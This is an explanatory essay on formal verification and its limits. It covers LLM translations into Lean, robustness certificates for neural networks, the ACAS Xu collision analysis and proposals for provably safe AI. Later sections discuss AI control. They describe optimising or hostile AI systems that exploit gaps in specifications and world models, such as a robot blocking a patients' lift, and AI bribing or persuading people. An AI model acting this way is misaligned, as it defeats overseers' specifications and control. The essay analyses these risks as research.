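In tests that removed one part of the tool at a time, skipping the translation lowered the score by 2.8 to 6.0 points in the version whose judge sees the formal statement. Letting the translator read the requirement lowered the overall score by 0.8 to 3.0 points, but the share of faulty statements caught fell by 6.0 to 8.8 points. This supports the idea behind the tool, since a translator that knows what the statement should mean tends to write that down. Removing some of the harmless rewrites from the judge's list changed the results very little, so the list wasn't revealing the answers.

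Most of the improvement came from fewer false alarms, and on Lean claimcheck was worse than the single model with the list at catching faulty statements. Of the benchmark's 665 faulty Lean statements, claimcheck rejected 88.4% and the single model rejected 95.9%, so claimcheck missed about 77 and the single model missed about 27. But claimcheck wrongly rejected about 80 of the 631 faithful statements, compared with about 186 for the single model. Claimcheck therefore suits a team that has to read every rejection by hand. For someone who mainly fears accepting a wrong theorem, it is better to use the single model, or to use both and review anything that either rejects.

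Stronger judges may not need the extra step. Gemini 3.7 Flash scored between 91.4 and 94.8 in a single call without the list, and claimcheck scored at most one point higher than Gemini did with the list. DeepSeek-v4-pro, a much weaker judge, gained up to 27.5 points over the plainest method. These comparisons used the version whose judge also sees the formal statement, which was the worse version for the main judge. They therefore don't show whether the fully separated version would help a strong judge.

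The benchmark's errors are also artificial. 92% of the faulty statements in Isabelle and 83% in Rocq are the correct statement with "not" in front, which is about the easiest error to catch. A separate paper, *Mathesis*, compared translating back with judging directly on Lean statements that models had written and people had labelled. Translating back scored 0.65 and judging directly scored 0.85, on a measure where 1 is perfect. The judge was an older model, DeepSeek-V3, but the result is a reason to be cautious about good scores on planted errors.

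### A theorem about no number at all

Mathematicians who use Lean face a simpler form of this problem, because there is no program and the theorem statement is the whole specification. If a language model makes a small error in translating a problem into Lean and then proves the translated statement, the checker accepts the proof even though it proves a different theorem from the one intended.

Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, retell a small example from FaithformBench, a benchmark that Cornish and colleagues published in 2026. The researchers took a step of mathematical reasoning and deliberately made it wrong: since 3^x = 5, it follows that 3^(x+2) = 51. The right answer is 45, because adding 2 to the exponent multiplies the result by 9. They gave the step to Kimina, a model that translates mathematics into Lean, and it produced this:

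```
theorem step (x : ℕ) (h : 3^x = 5) : 3^(x+2) = 51
```

The symbol ℕ makes x a natural number, which the original step never required. The solution to 3^x = 5 is about 1.46, so no natural number satisfies the assumption `h`. The theorem is therefore vacuous, and Lean will accept a proof that the result is 51, 45 or 1,000.

The Lean line has the same equations as the original and differs in one symbol, so a reader who skims it could miss the change. A check for contradictory assumptions would catch this error, but it wouldn't catch a translation that covers only an easier special case.

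According to Tolmach and Klaus, Cornish and colleagues found such silent corrections in every specially trained translation model they tested, most often in the models that were best at translating correct statements. This is a problem for using Lean to check a model's reasoning, because the translation can correct the mistake that the check was meant to find. Tolmach and Klaus also cite a study of graduate-level mathematics in which 89.5% of an AI agent's Lean statements compiled but only 60.5% were faithful to the original.

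### Why practitioners use it anyway

Tolmach and Klaus work for Runtime Verification, a company that sells formal verification, so they have an interest in the method and in the claim that it takes experts. They describe how Boris Cherny, who leads the programming tool Claude Code at Anthropic, had Claude Opus 5.5 formalise a piece of the company's software, mostly in Lean. A couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of changes that fixed bugs. Tolmach and Klaus call this good news because writing a formal model forces people and AI systems to spell out their assumptions.

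Wrong specifications do less harm in this kind of bug-finding than in proof. If a proof fails because the specification is wrong, somebody investigates the supposed bug, finds that the program is fine and loses an hour. Keles makes a similar point about testing. People can read and check a bug report, whereas a claim to have verified a whole system rests on definitions that few people look at.

When a language model reads a program and describes it in Lean, the proof is about the description, so Tolmach and Klaus object to treating it as evidence that the code is correct. They cite an experiment in which researchers asked Claude for a formal model of Etcd, a database that uses a published protocol called Raft to keep its copies consistent. Claude returned essentially the model from the appendix of the Raft paper, which passed every check but had little to do with Etcd. In the same benchmark,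 nearly all the descriptions written by leading language models had correct syntax, but they scored only about 46% on agreement with the real code.

One recommendation for proofs about a program is to translate the program into a formal model with a tool that follows fixed rules, instead of having a language model do it. Correcting an error in one rule then corrects the translation of every program that uses the rule. An easier safeguard is to run the formal model and the program on the same random inputs and compare the results. This catches some translation errors but does not prove that none remain.

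Keles is very optimistic about formal verification but wants people to stop using the phrase "formally verified software". He argues that they should instead name the verified properties, the system they apply to and the proof's assumptions. Readers could once do without these details. A team that had spent years on a proof had a reputation to protect and was unlikely to have proved something trivial, and other specialists would study the result and build on it. A proof that a model produced overnight has neither safeguard. Some recent announcements, including Anthropic's, do state their limits. Keles expects more from verification for parts such as databases, whose correct behaviour people can define, than for user interfaces, where much depends on taste.

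## Specifications for neural networks

Keles expects verification to work best where people can define correct behaviour, which is very hard to do for recognising pedestrians. A camera image reaches the program as a grid of numbers, and a specification would have to state which grids show a pedestrian. Any written rule would have to handle people with umbrellas, people half hidden behind vans, and life-size advertisements on the backs of buses. Engineers train a neural network on labelled photographs because they can recognise a pedestrian but can't write the rule.

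The labelled photographs fix the right answer only for the photographs in the collection, whereas a postcondition has to cover every photograph a car's camera might take. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, write the missing specification as a function O, which gives the true label of any image, or a "garbage" mark if the image shows nothing a person could label. A network f is right if f(x) = O(x) for every image x that has a label. This condition is exactly what people want, but no verifier can use it, because finding O(x) requires showing x to people.

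*The CAISAR Platform* (2025) explains that it is often impractical or impossible to specify what a model should do with images and text, so most research has concentrated on proving a narrower property, local robustness.

### The same label nearby

Even very accurate networks can change their answer when somebody alters an image too slightly for people to notice. The demand that they shouldn't is easy to formalise, as *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) points out, because it never mentions what a pedestrian is. A network f is locally robust at an image x if:

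f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

‖x′ − x‖ is the distance between the two images, often measured as the largest change in any one colour value, and ε (epsilon) is the largest distance allowed. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 values from 0 to 255. If ε is 8/255 of the full range, each value may move up or down by as much as 8, which allows up to about 10<sup>3,780</sup> different images. Nobody can test them all, so verifiers calculate with ranges of values.

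Take a toy network with two inputs, a and b. It computes max(0, a − b) and max(0, b − a), subtracts the second result from the first, and answers "pedestrian" if the difference is positive. For a = 0.8 and b = 0.3 the difference is 0.5. With ε = 0.1, a proof of local robustness goes like this:

1. a lies between 0.7 and 0.9, and b between 0.2 and 0.4.
2. So a − b lies between 0.3 and 0.7, and b − a is always negative.
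3. So the difference is at least 0.3, and the answer is "pedestrian" for every allowed a and b.

With ε = 0.3, the allowed inputs include a = 0.5 and b = 0.6. The difference is then −0.1, which is a counterexample.

A ReLU is the operation max(0, ·), and real networks contain thousands or millions of them. The calculated ranges usually get looser from layer to layer until they no longer prove anything. A verifier then splits the problem into cases, such as whether the input to a particular ReLU is positive, and recalculates the ranges for each case. With n ReLUs there can be 2<sup>n</sup> cases. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) showed that proving even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete, which means roughly that no known method is fast for all of them.

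A certificate of local robustness covers one network, one image and one ε, and it doesn't establish that the label is right. If a network classifies a pedestrian as a lamppost, a verifier may well prove that it gives every nearby image the same label. A network that labels everything "pedestrian" is locally robust at every image and for any ε, much as the program that returned an empty list met the first sorting contract.

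A network can be locally robust at an image that it mislabels, so researchers report certified accuracy, the share of test images that the network labels correctly and at which it has been proved locally robust. Calculating this figure requires images with known labels. For a new, unlabeled photograph from a car's camera, a verifier can show that small changes wouldn't alter the network's answer, but not that the answer is correct.

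### When the digit changes and the label doesn't

The formula relies on the domain assumption that no image within distance ε of x shows something else. Tramèr and colleagues tested this assumption on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits whose pixel values range from 0 to 1. Another team had trained a classifier with a certified accuracy of 87% at ε = 0.4, meaning that for 87% of the test images, no change of up to 0.4 per pixel could make it give a label other than the original digit.

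Tramèr and colleagues altered digits within that limit to make them look like other digits. For each original, their program searched for the image of a different digit that came closest to it after small shifts and rotations, then used that image to alter the original. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand, in an image editor that enforced the limit. Forty people then labelled altered and unaltered digits, and an alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label.

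| | 100 digits altered by program | 50 digits altered by hand |
|---|---|---|
| People saw a different digit | 37% | 88% |
| Certified classifier kept the original label | 96% | Not reported |
| Certified classifier agreed with people | 63% | 12% |

(The paper's introduction gives 60% instead of 63%.)

All of the people agreed on 98 of 100 unaltered digits, so they weren't careless. The proof was also correct, and the classifier kept its label as the certificate guaranteed, but for many of these images it should have changed the label.

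A classifier could earn such a certificate by first rounding every pixel to 0 or 1. At ε = 0.4, a pixel of value 1 can drop to 0.6 and a pixel of value 0 can rise to 0.4. Rounding would undo all these changes on a purely black-and-white digit, even though a person looking at the greys sees a new shape.

A smaller ε helps only partly. At ε = 0.3, the program still changed what people saw in 21% of cases. A limit small enough to be safe also excludes many harmless changes. Shifting a digit sideways by one pixel may change some pixels from 0 to 1, far beyond any of these limits, but people still read the same digit.

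The specification could be repaired with a distance measure that always places two images of the same digit closer together than images of different digits, but Tramèr and colleagues show that finding one is as hard as building a perfect classifier. With such a measure, someone could keep one labelled example of each digit, give every new image the label of the nearest example, and always be right. Anyone able to write a faithful version of local robustness would therefore already have solved the problem the network was meant to solve. The argument doesn't depend on the experiment, and it applies to pedestrians as well as digits.

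Training for robustness also made the problem worse. The program altered digits at ε = 0.4, and people read some of them differently afterward. An ordinary classifier agreed with people on 51% of those digits. Five classifiers built to be robust agreed on 8% to 27%, although some of them were not designed for changes this large.

Tramèr and colleagues used MNIST because it was the only image collection on which anyone had achieved strong robustness. A change of 0.4 is very large. For small colour photographs, they cite evidence that a change of 25/255 can fool people. Researchers now certify classifiers of such photographs for changes of 8/255 or less, which probably seldom alter what a photograph shows. The weakness of these certificates is that they cover only such small changes.

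### Forty-five networks and a collision

Some networks have inputs with a physical meaning, so people can write rules about those inputs. One example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. For an early prototype, its designers compressed a huge table of precomputed advice into 45 small networks. Each network takes five numbers: the distance, direction and heading of the other aircraft (the intruder), and the speeds of both aircraft. It outputs one of five advisories: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to either side. The system chooses which network to use based on its previous advisory and the time until the two aircraft are at the same height.

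Katz and colleagues proved that the networks always advise "clear of conflict" if the intruder is far enough away, and never do so if it is close and on a collision course. A pilot could read and judge these rules, which makes them much better specifications than distances between pixels. But each rule covers a single answer from a single network, so a system that ordered a left turn one second and a right turn the next would satisfy a rule that it must order a turn. The requirement is that the aircraft don't collide, which depends on many answers in a row and on how the aircraft move between them.

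Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the whole loop by working backwards from collisions:

1. They divided all possible collisions into about 1.27 million groups. A collision meant that the aircraft were within 500 feet of each other horizontally, with no vertical separation left.
2. For each group, they calculated where the aircraft could have been one second earlier, given the networks' advisories. To keep the number of cases finite, they rounded positions, headings and speeds before passing them to the networks.
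3. They repeated this until no earlier situation was possible or the aircraft were more than 60,760 feet apart, where the system isn't yet active. If they got that far, they had found an encounter that starts safely and ends in a collision.
4. They replayed such encounters with the original networks, without rounding.

The analysis made five assumptions:

- The intruder flies in a straight line at constant speed.
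- The drone also keeps a constant speed, and its heading command can change once a second.
- Turns happen at exactly 1.5 or 3 degrees per second.
- The sensors make no errors.
- The drone follows every advisory exactly and at once.

A real aircraft would face harder conditions in almost every respect. These assumptions would have limited the value of a successful proof, but they make the failure more convincing, because sensor errors or a slow pilot cannot explain it.

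The search usually found a collision in less than a minute, and drones controlled by the original networks collided too. In one encounter, the system ordered a turn as soon as the intruder came within range, but the drone was too slow to get clear. In another, the drone was already moving away from the intruder's path when the system turned it back. In a third, the system switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the collision, just as the measured direction of the intruder jumped from −180 to 180 degrees. These angles are the same direction, but the network receives them as numbers at opposite ends of a scale.

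Bak and Tran proved that the system with rounded inputs avoids every collision under the five assumptions if the drone flies at between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. At 964 feet per second, they found a collision with the original networks.

Random testing would have found some of the problems. In simulations with both aircraft at the same height, an average of 17 in 1.5 million encounters ended in a collision. But in 150 million such simulations, no collision involved a drone flying faster than 452 feet per second, while the backward search found a collision at 882 feet per second. These results do not show that a system in service is unsafe, because the networks were an early prototype.

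### What verifiers can handle in 2026

Researchers still use the same networks to compare verification tools. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on 13 tools and 3,618 questions about whether a given network has a given property. In the main part of the competition, the winner, α,β-CROWN, answered 3,164 of 3,373 questions, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples.

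Some of the ACAS Xu verification queries originally took days or never finished. Three tools now answer all 186 with a limit of about two minutes per query. The ten properties behind those queries still concern only the network's response to one input at a time, so none of them covers whether the drone collides.

The table gives the best result on four groups of questions.

| Networks | Parameters | Inputs that vary | Proved | Counterexample | Unsolved |
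|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Safety certificates for control systems | 1,000 to 4,000 | 2 to 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Image generators | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | 8 | 12 | 1 |
| Classifiers for small photographs (CIFAR-100) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |

A network's size usually means its number of parameters, the values it learns in training. Size alone is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The tools did better on image generators with up to 68 million parameters than on much smaller classifiers, probably in part because only five of the generators' inputs could vary. The people who proposed the photograph questions had also removed the easiest ones.

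The largest network in the competition, an image classifier called VGG16, has 138 million parameters, but some of the 18 questions about it allowed only a single pixel to change. The competition also included transformers, the type of network behind language models. These were image classifiers with 68,000 to 76,000 parameters, whereas large language models have billions. The designers kept the classifiers small so that verifiers could handle them, and the classifiers recognised only about 60% of unaltered images.

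One of the competition's contributors also measured the certified accuracy of classifiers trained with recent methods, on 10,000 test images each:

| Images | ε | Right on unaltered images | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (ten kinds of object) | 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% |
| TinyImageNet (200 kinds) | 1/255 | 41.2% | 27.8% |

At 8/255, the classifier is certified on about one image in three and misclassifies more than four in ten unaltered images. An ordinary classifier without a certificate would be better for recognising objects, unless deliberate tampering were the main concern.

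The verifiers must also be trusted. Ladner and colleagues recorded 94 answers from the fourth-placed tool and one from the winner that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The second-placed tool, Vibecheck, had none, although its developers wrote it with Claude Code in two months. The competition doesn't yet require tools to output proofs that another program could check, as Lean does, but its organisers name this as a long-term goal.

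### Have the properties come closer to the need?

Local robustness is still the most widely studied property in neural network verification, according to *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026), and *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) reports that most existing work uses it as the specification.

Part of the reason was the competition's old format for writing properties, which could not compare several runs of a network or two different networks. A new version, released in 2026, can do both. It can express monotonicity, for example the rule that a larger input must never give a smaller output, and global robustness, which compares pairs of nearby inputs instead of starting from one chosen image. Global robustness is a broader guarantee, but a network that labels every image "pedestrian" still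 satisfies it. The 2026 competition included new questions about monotonicity in the ACAS Xu networks and about adaptive cruise control. The organisers had not yet received descriptions of these questions, so it is too early to judge how close they come to what a driver or pilot needs.

Chatbots provide an example with a clearer purpose. European law requires a chatbot to disclose that it isn't human when somebody asks, so a small classifier has to recognise the question however the user phrases it. The researchers took known questions and generated variants with typos, different words and different phrasing. Another model turned each variant into 30 numbers. The property to prove is that the classifier recognises every point in the smallest box containing all the variants of a question. This property is closer to what users need than a limit on pixel changes. But a user may phrase the question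 in a way that falls outside every box, and the proof assumes that the model that turns sentences into numbers works correctly.

Specifications for control systems have come furthest. The safety certificates in the table address the fault that Bak and Tran found in the ACAS Xu properties, because the certificates' developers built a description of the physical system into the network that the tool checks. The tool can then check whether a system that starts in a safe state stays in one. So far this works for systems described by two to six numbers. The description is still a domain assumption, and in a similar set of questions about a small drone, the drone's motion comes from another trained network that only approximates the real dynamics.

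The image generators in the table are an attempt to do the same for cameras. Nobody can write down what a car 20 metres ahead looks like, so the researchers trained one network to draw it, given a distance and four numbers that represent the surroundings. A second network estimates the distance from the picture. The property to be proved is that this estimate stays close to the distance given to the generator, which is close to what a driver wants from a camera. A proof covers every picture the generator can draw within the chosen input ranges, but it doesn't cover a real car with a mattress on its roof unless the generator has learned to draw one.

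## Proposals to guarantee AI safety by proof

A neural network that generates images of cars gives a verifier a mathematical model of one thing a camera might see. Some researchers want to extend this approach to AI systems that could act almost anywhere. They would describe mathematically how a system's actions affect the world, write a formula for the effects people accept, and let the system act only after a machine has checked a proof that the formula will hold. They expect AI systems that are more capable than people and possibly hostile, and they doubt that testing could show such systems are safe.

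### Machines that demand a proof

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, argue that only proof can give people guaranteed control of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. Their argument relies on the fact that finding a proof can take an enormous search, but checking one takes little compute. The checker for the proof system Metamath is about 300 lines of Python. People could therefore let an AI system they don't trust write a program and its proof, as long as they keep control of the checker, because no system, however intelligent, can prove a false theorem.

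Proof-carrying code, an idea from George Necula's 1998 thesis, is software that comes with a proof that it meets a specification. A computer can check the proof before running the program. Tegmark and Omohundro want to extend this to physical devices, with tamper-resistant hardware that checks for compliance before a drone takes off or a laboratory machine makes a strand of DNA. In their example, terrorists use AI to design a virus, hire a laboratory to make it and spread it with drones. The design software, the chips it runs on, the laboratory's machine and the drones would each work only with a proof of safety.

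They divide the work into discovering an algorithm, writing the specification, writing the program and proving that the program meets the specification. AI would do all of this except write the specification. They want people to write that, with AI helping them notice omissions. They expect that the finished programs would generally not be neural networks, which look too messy to verify. Other AI tools would extract what a network has learned and rewrite it as ordinary code.

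"Provably Safe Systems" (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) doesn't claim to know how to formalise "don't drive humanity extinct". It suggests starting with easier specifications, such as that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. Even this specification doesn't require the credentials to be hard to guess. According to the paper, the code that guarded US nuclear missiles against unauthorised launch was 00000000 for 15 years. A lock proved to open only for the right code would still have opened for anyone who typed eight zeros.

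Their argument that proof is the *only* path goes like this:

1. By Gödel's completeness theorem, a statement that is true in every model of a set of axioms has a proof from those axioms.
2. Computers have a finite number of states, so if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it.
3. A powerful hostile AI may find that way.
4. People therefore need systems whose safety has a proof.

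The lack of a safety proof is a reason for caution with a hostile AI, but it doesn't show that the system is flawed. It shows only that the axioms allow a violation, and the violation may occur in some other system that satisfies them. Without an assumption about the damper, for example, nobody could prove that a zoo turnstile keeps out people who haven't paid, but a turnstile with a good damper may never let one in. If the axioms describe a finite machine completely, every true property has a proof, if only by going through every state. But a memory of 1,000 bits has about 10<sup>301</sup> states, so people may never find the proof.

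The argument also assumes that somebody has already written down a safety property. Gödel's theorem links formulas to proofs and has no bearing on whether a formula captures safety. Tegmark and Omohundro compare their scheme to drug approval, where a company must satisfy a regulator before it can sell. But drug regulators rely on trials in patients, which can reveal reactions that nobody thought to specify, and a chip that checks proofs runs no comparable test.

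### A guarantee relative to a model

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out a broader family of proposals that share three components. Its 17 authors include Tegmark and Omohundro, the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and Clark Barrett, who worked on Reluplex. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects the outside world. The safety specification is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces evidence, which anyone can audit, that the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model.

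To count as "guaranteed safe", a system has to meet three conditions:

- The specification encodes how much risk society accepts, ideally after collective deliberation.
- The verifier gives a quantitative guarantee that the system satisfies the specification with respect to the world model.
- The world model covers every potential future effect of the system and its environment that is relevant to the specification. Where feasible, it errs towards including too much.

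The guarantee can be a proof that nothing will ever go wrong, a proven upper limit on the probability of harm, or an estimate of such a limit that becomes more accurate with more computation. Dalrymple and colleagues grade verifiers from 0 (no quantitative guarantee) to 10 (a proof short enough for people to read), and want at least level 8 for strong guarantees. At that level, a tester who stops after a finite time knows how much of the system's behaviour remains unexamined.

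In Jackson and Zave's terms, the world model contains the domain assumptions, and the safety specification is the requirement in formal notation. Proving that a system meets this specification within the world model is an improvement on proving something about a network's answers. But there is no further specification to check the safety specification against, and no verifier can establish that the world model includes every relevant effect, because someone would need to know which effects are relevant.

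World models have grades too, from no model, through black-box simulators and models audited by experts, to models proved to be sound simplifications of the laws of physics. People are the hardest part to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the model should allow a set of possible human behaviours rather than try to predict what a person will do. The verifier must then consider every behaviour in the set.

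Verifying a self-driving car against everything a pedestrian could do is sound, but it can force the car to go very slowly. A pedestrian who stands a metre from the car's path and can step out at 2 metres per second could be in its way in half a second. A car that brakes at 8 metres per second squared can stop in that time only if it is travelling at 4 metres per second (about 14 km/h) or less, even if it reacts instantly. It would have to slow to that speed whenever it passed someone standing that close. If the designers assume that pedestrians don't step out without looking, the car can go faster, but the guarantee then depends on pedestrians looking.

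World models can also simply be wrong. In a footnote, Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple way to include that doubt. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and somebody has proved that the system meets the specification for n steps in the model, then it should meet it in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)<sup>n</sup>. With ε at one in a million and one step per second, the guarantee fades like this:

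| Period | Steps | Guaranteed chance of meeting the specification |
|---|---|---|
| 17 minutes | 1,000 | 99.9% |
| One day | 86,400 | 91.7% |
| 11.6 days | 1,000,000 | 36.8% |
| 116 days | 10,000,000 | 0.005% |

These are lower limits, and the system may do much better. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest deploying a system for a limited time and shutting it down unless it passes verification again. That makes each proof easier, but a hundred consecutive one-day guarantees multiply to the same low bound as one hundred-day guarantee. Stopping helps mainly because people can correct the model between deployments.

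The formula also leaves out doubt about the safety specification. That doubt sets a separate upper limit on any total, as in Littlewood and Rushby's calculation.

### Eight grades of specification

Dalrymple and colleagues grade safety specifications from 0 to 7. The last column gives examples for a robot that carries medicine around a hospital.

| Level | Specification | For the hospital robot |
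|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | |
| 1 | A pool of people judges whether the system is safe | Staff watch the robot and rate it |
| 2 | Natural language, interpreted by a black-box AI | "Don't hurt anyone" |
| 3 | Formal rules, written by hand, for limited properties that are easy to express | Never move faster than 1 metre per second |
| 4 | Logic at the top, with neural networks linking some concepts to the physical world | Never touch anything the network classes as a person |
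| 5 | Many parts, written by AI and all audited by people | Hundreds of such rules |
| 6 | Formal rules, written by hand, for comprehensive safety properties | Never cause harm, with definitions of "cause" and "harm" |
| 7 | Everything people might want, in all contexts | |

The levels of specification are ordered by how much safety each would give "if successfully implemented", so the ranking assumes that each specification is correct. A correct speed limit at level 3 protects patients better than an incomplete definition of harm at level 6. The speed limit is also easier to get right, since a nurse can read it and a technician can measure it. Level 4 depends on a network to recognise people, and nobody can specify what a person looks like. Level 7 is a faithful specification of everything, which nobody knows how to write.

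Dalrymple and colleagues discuss several ways to obtain specifications and are open about the difficulties.

People could write the specifications by hand. This is routine for controllers with a well-defined job, such as keeping a drone inside a safe region, but becomes much harder as the job becomes more open-ended. A rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice would require a detailed model of the world, because whether advice harms someone depends on facts outside the conversation. A rule that the chatbot must never give advice it believes to be harmful would avoid this problem, but would require a reliable way to find out what it believes.

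A system could also learn the specification from data about people's behaviour, usually as a reward function that scores outcomes. Even unlimited data often leaves several functions that fit equally well. If nurses always take the corridor past the pharmacy, the data don't show whether they prefer it because it is shorter or because it avoids waking patients. A related approach treats the task as a game in which only the human knows the reward and the machine must keep learning about it from the human. Both approaches require designers to assume something about how people's actions reveal their preferences.

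Specifying a whole system is sometimes easier than specifying its parts. For example, a rule that a self-driving car doesn't hit anyone is much easier to formalise than a rule for recognising pedestrians. But the difficulty then moves to the world model, which has to describe how people appear in camera images.

Dalrymple and colleagues expect AI to help by proposing specifications, criticising them, and finding cases where two candidate specifications differ. The last of these is the most promising, provided that the two candidates are written by different authors.

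The paper's examples include a household robot whose specification includes "ensuring no harm comes to humans", and a climate management system whose specification requires a stable climate and a healthy ecosystem. These are sensible requirements, but they are in English. Nobody has started translating them into formulas, which is the step where most specification errors arise.

### When the search finds the gap

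A weak specification does limited damage when the program is a person's honest attempt at the job. Someone writing a sorting program doesn't return an empty list just because the specification allows it. A capable AI system that searches many plans for the best one the specification permits may choose a plan that, like the empty list, meets the specification without doing the job.

A hospital robot has to deliver medicine quickly, and somebody has proved that it never touches a person or exceeds its speed limit. It can save time by parking in the doorway of the patients' lift while it unloads, so that the lift is still there when it comes back. Patients on their way to surgery then have to wait, but the proof remains valid because nobody has written a rule about blocking the lift.

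How often the robot blocks the lift depends on how many plans it considers. Suppose one permitted plan in a hundred blocks the lift, and every plan that does so is faster than every plan that doesn't. The robot draws k permitted plans at random and chooses the fastest. It blocks the lift if any of those k plans does, which has probability 1 − 0.99<sup>k</sup>.

| Plans compared | Chance that the robot blocks the lift |
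|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% |

Every row uses the same specification. Someone who tested the robot with the weakest search would see a blocked lift once in a hundred deliveries, and might reasonably call it a rare fault.

This result assumes that blocking the lift saves time. If blocking it made no difference to speed, the robot's chance of choosing such a plan would stay at 1% however many plans it compared. If plans that block the lift were always slower, comparing two plans would reduce the chance to one in 10,000, and a better search would make the robot safer. So optimisation makes an omission more dangerous when the specification permits the bad behaviour, the behaviour helps with whatever the system is optimising, and the system searches widely enough to find it. The second condition is common, since people usually need a rule where breaking it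 would save somebody time or money.

Dalrymple and colleagues discuss a version of this problem as Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one when people aim at it. A proxy for harm that works in ordinary situations may fail once a system optimises against it, so they conclude that a specification may need to be highly accurate when the system is good at planning. They also require that a system be able to satisfy its safety specification completely, so that it gains nothing by pushing further. This removes the pressure to optimise against the specification itself, but the robot has already fully satisfied its two rules, and the pressure on the lift comes from the aim of being fast.

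A conservative specification can prevent the problem. It allows only behaviour that the requirement also allows, but it forbids some harmless behaviour too. The hospital could restrict the robot to the service corridor and the goods lift. However many plans the robot then searched, it would find none that blocks the patients' lift, because no permitted plan involves that lift. Deliveries would be slower, and the robot couldn't reach some wards. A robot that never left its charger would satisfy almost any safety specification, but it would deliver nothing.

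Whether a specification is conservative is again a question about the requirement. If firefighters use the goods lift to evacuate patients, the new rule has the same flaw as the old ones. But the reviewers' job is easier, because they have to examine one corridor and one lift for anything that could go wrong instead of imagining everything a robot might do in a hospital.

The same kind of search can find errors in the world model. A system looking for plans that are fast and safe according to the model will tend to choose some that look safe only because the model is wrong about them. An ε measured during ordinary operation may then be far too small for the plans the system picks, which would make the table of fading guarantees too optimistic. Dalrymple and colleagues propose watching for signs that the model is inaccurate while the system runs and handing over to a trustworthy backup if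 they appear, which works if the signs come before the harm.

The first table understates the danger from a hostile system, because such a system looks for omissions in the specification on purpose, even when they wouldn't save it time. The proof stops it from doing anything the specification forbids, which gives it every reason to look for what the specification omits.

### Objections and replies

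Most critics focus on the world model. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson compares the proposals to the modelling structural engineers use to calculate forces and estimate tolerances for buildings and bridges. He argues that the proposals go far beyond this by adding a formal safety specification, from which their supporters hope to get very strong proofs.

Proponents of these proposals also cite bridges. Dalrymple and colleagues report that about 25% of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that better theory later cut failures to less than 0.4% per decade. This is good evidence that imperfect models of the physical world can make things much safer. It is weaker evidence for proof, since engineers achieved the improvement with calculations, safety margins and inspections. Bridges also carry traffic that isn't trying to collapse them,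 whereas the proposed guarantees are meant to hold against an adversary searching for a way to cause failure.

To the objection that the world is too complex to model accurately enough, Dalrymple and colleagues have three replies.

- A world model can include its own uncertainty, so the guarantee becomes weaker where the model is less reliable. This is fair as far as it goes. It covers the things that the modellers know they are unsure about, and the engineers who built the early-warning station at Thule didn't know to be unsure about the moon.
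- An AI system that could reliably carry out complicated and dangerous plans must be able to predict the world well, so sufficiently accurate models must be possible. But an attacker needs a model that is accurate about one plan that works, and a verifier needs one that is accurate about every plan the system might propose. The attacker's model may also exist only inside a network that nobody can audit.
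- Any strategy for safe AI relies on some assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This seems right, and is probably the best argument for the approach. People can't dispute an assumption that nobody has written down, as Airbus's assumption about failures of a single unit shows. It is an argument for writing the model, though, more than for calling the result a guarantee.

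An older objection is that a proof based on current physics might lose its relevance when physicists revise their theories. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, quoted in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), raised this point and doubted that "provably safe" AGI was feasible. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that today's theories are accurate in certain domains, that effects such as quantum gravity appear irrelevant to current AI systems, and that a specification can require the system to stay within the domains where the theories hold. Their answer is more convincing, because the failures that have harmed people so far, such as the dives over Western Australia, did not depend on unknown physics.

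The same work quotes a suspicion that proving anything interesting about an extremely complex system is most likely impossible. Omohundro has replied to such doubts, in the comments on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, that people should design systems whose safety can be verified. The halting problem illustrates his point. No program can decide for every program whether it will eventually stop. But programmers don't have to deal with every program, and can write loops that obviously stop, such as ones that count down to zero. Dafny already requires programmers to show something similar.

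That is a good reply for anything people are free to redesign, but it doesn't help with parts of the world that already exist, such as patients, weather and pedestrians. Tegmark and Omohundro want to replace much of what exists, from chip factories to the machines that make DNA. Omohundro accepts that the transition to provably safe replacements will be very challenging and "may involve great hardship and loss of life".

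In another comment, Omohundro describes modelling systems formally and designing them so that "adversaries in a specified class provably cannot break specified safety criteria", for instance by making a chip leak its cryptographic keys. People must specify both the criteria and the class of adversaries. The criteria can be incomplete, as with the robot, and the class of adversaries can be wrong, like the description of cheaters in the QBFT proof.

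An AI system could also act outside the protected machines, for example by persuading people. Tegmark and Omohundro propose that humans alone shouldn't control the most dangerous facilities, because an AI could bribe, blackmail or persuade them. They would have hardware allow each action only under precisely specified conditions. But people still have to write those conditions, and an AI could bribe or persuade them beforehand.

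### A change of course at ARIA

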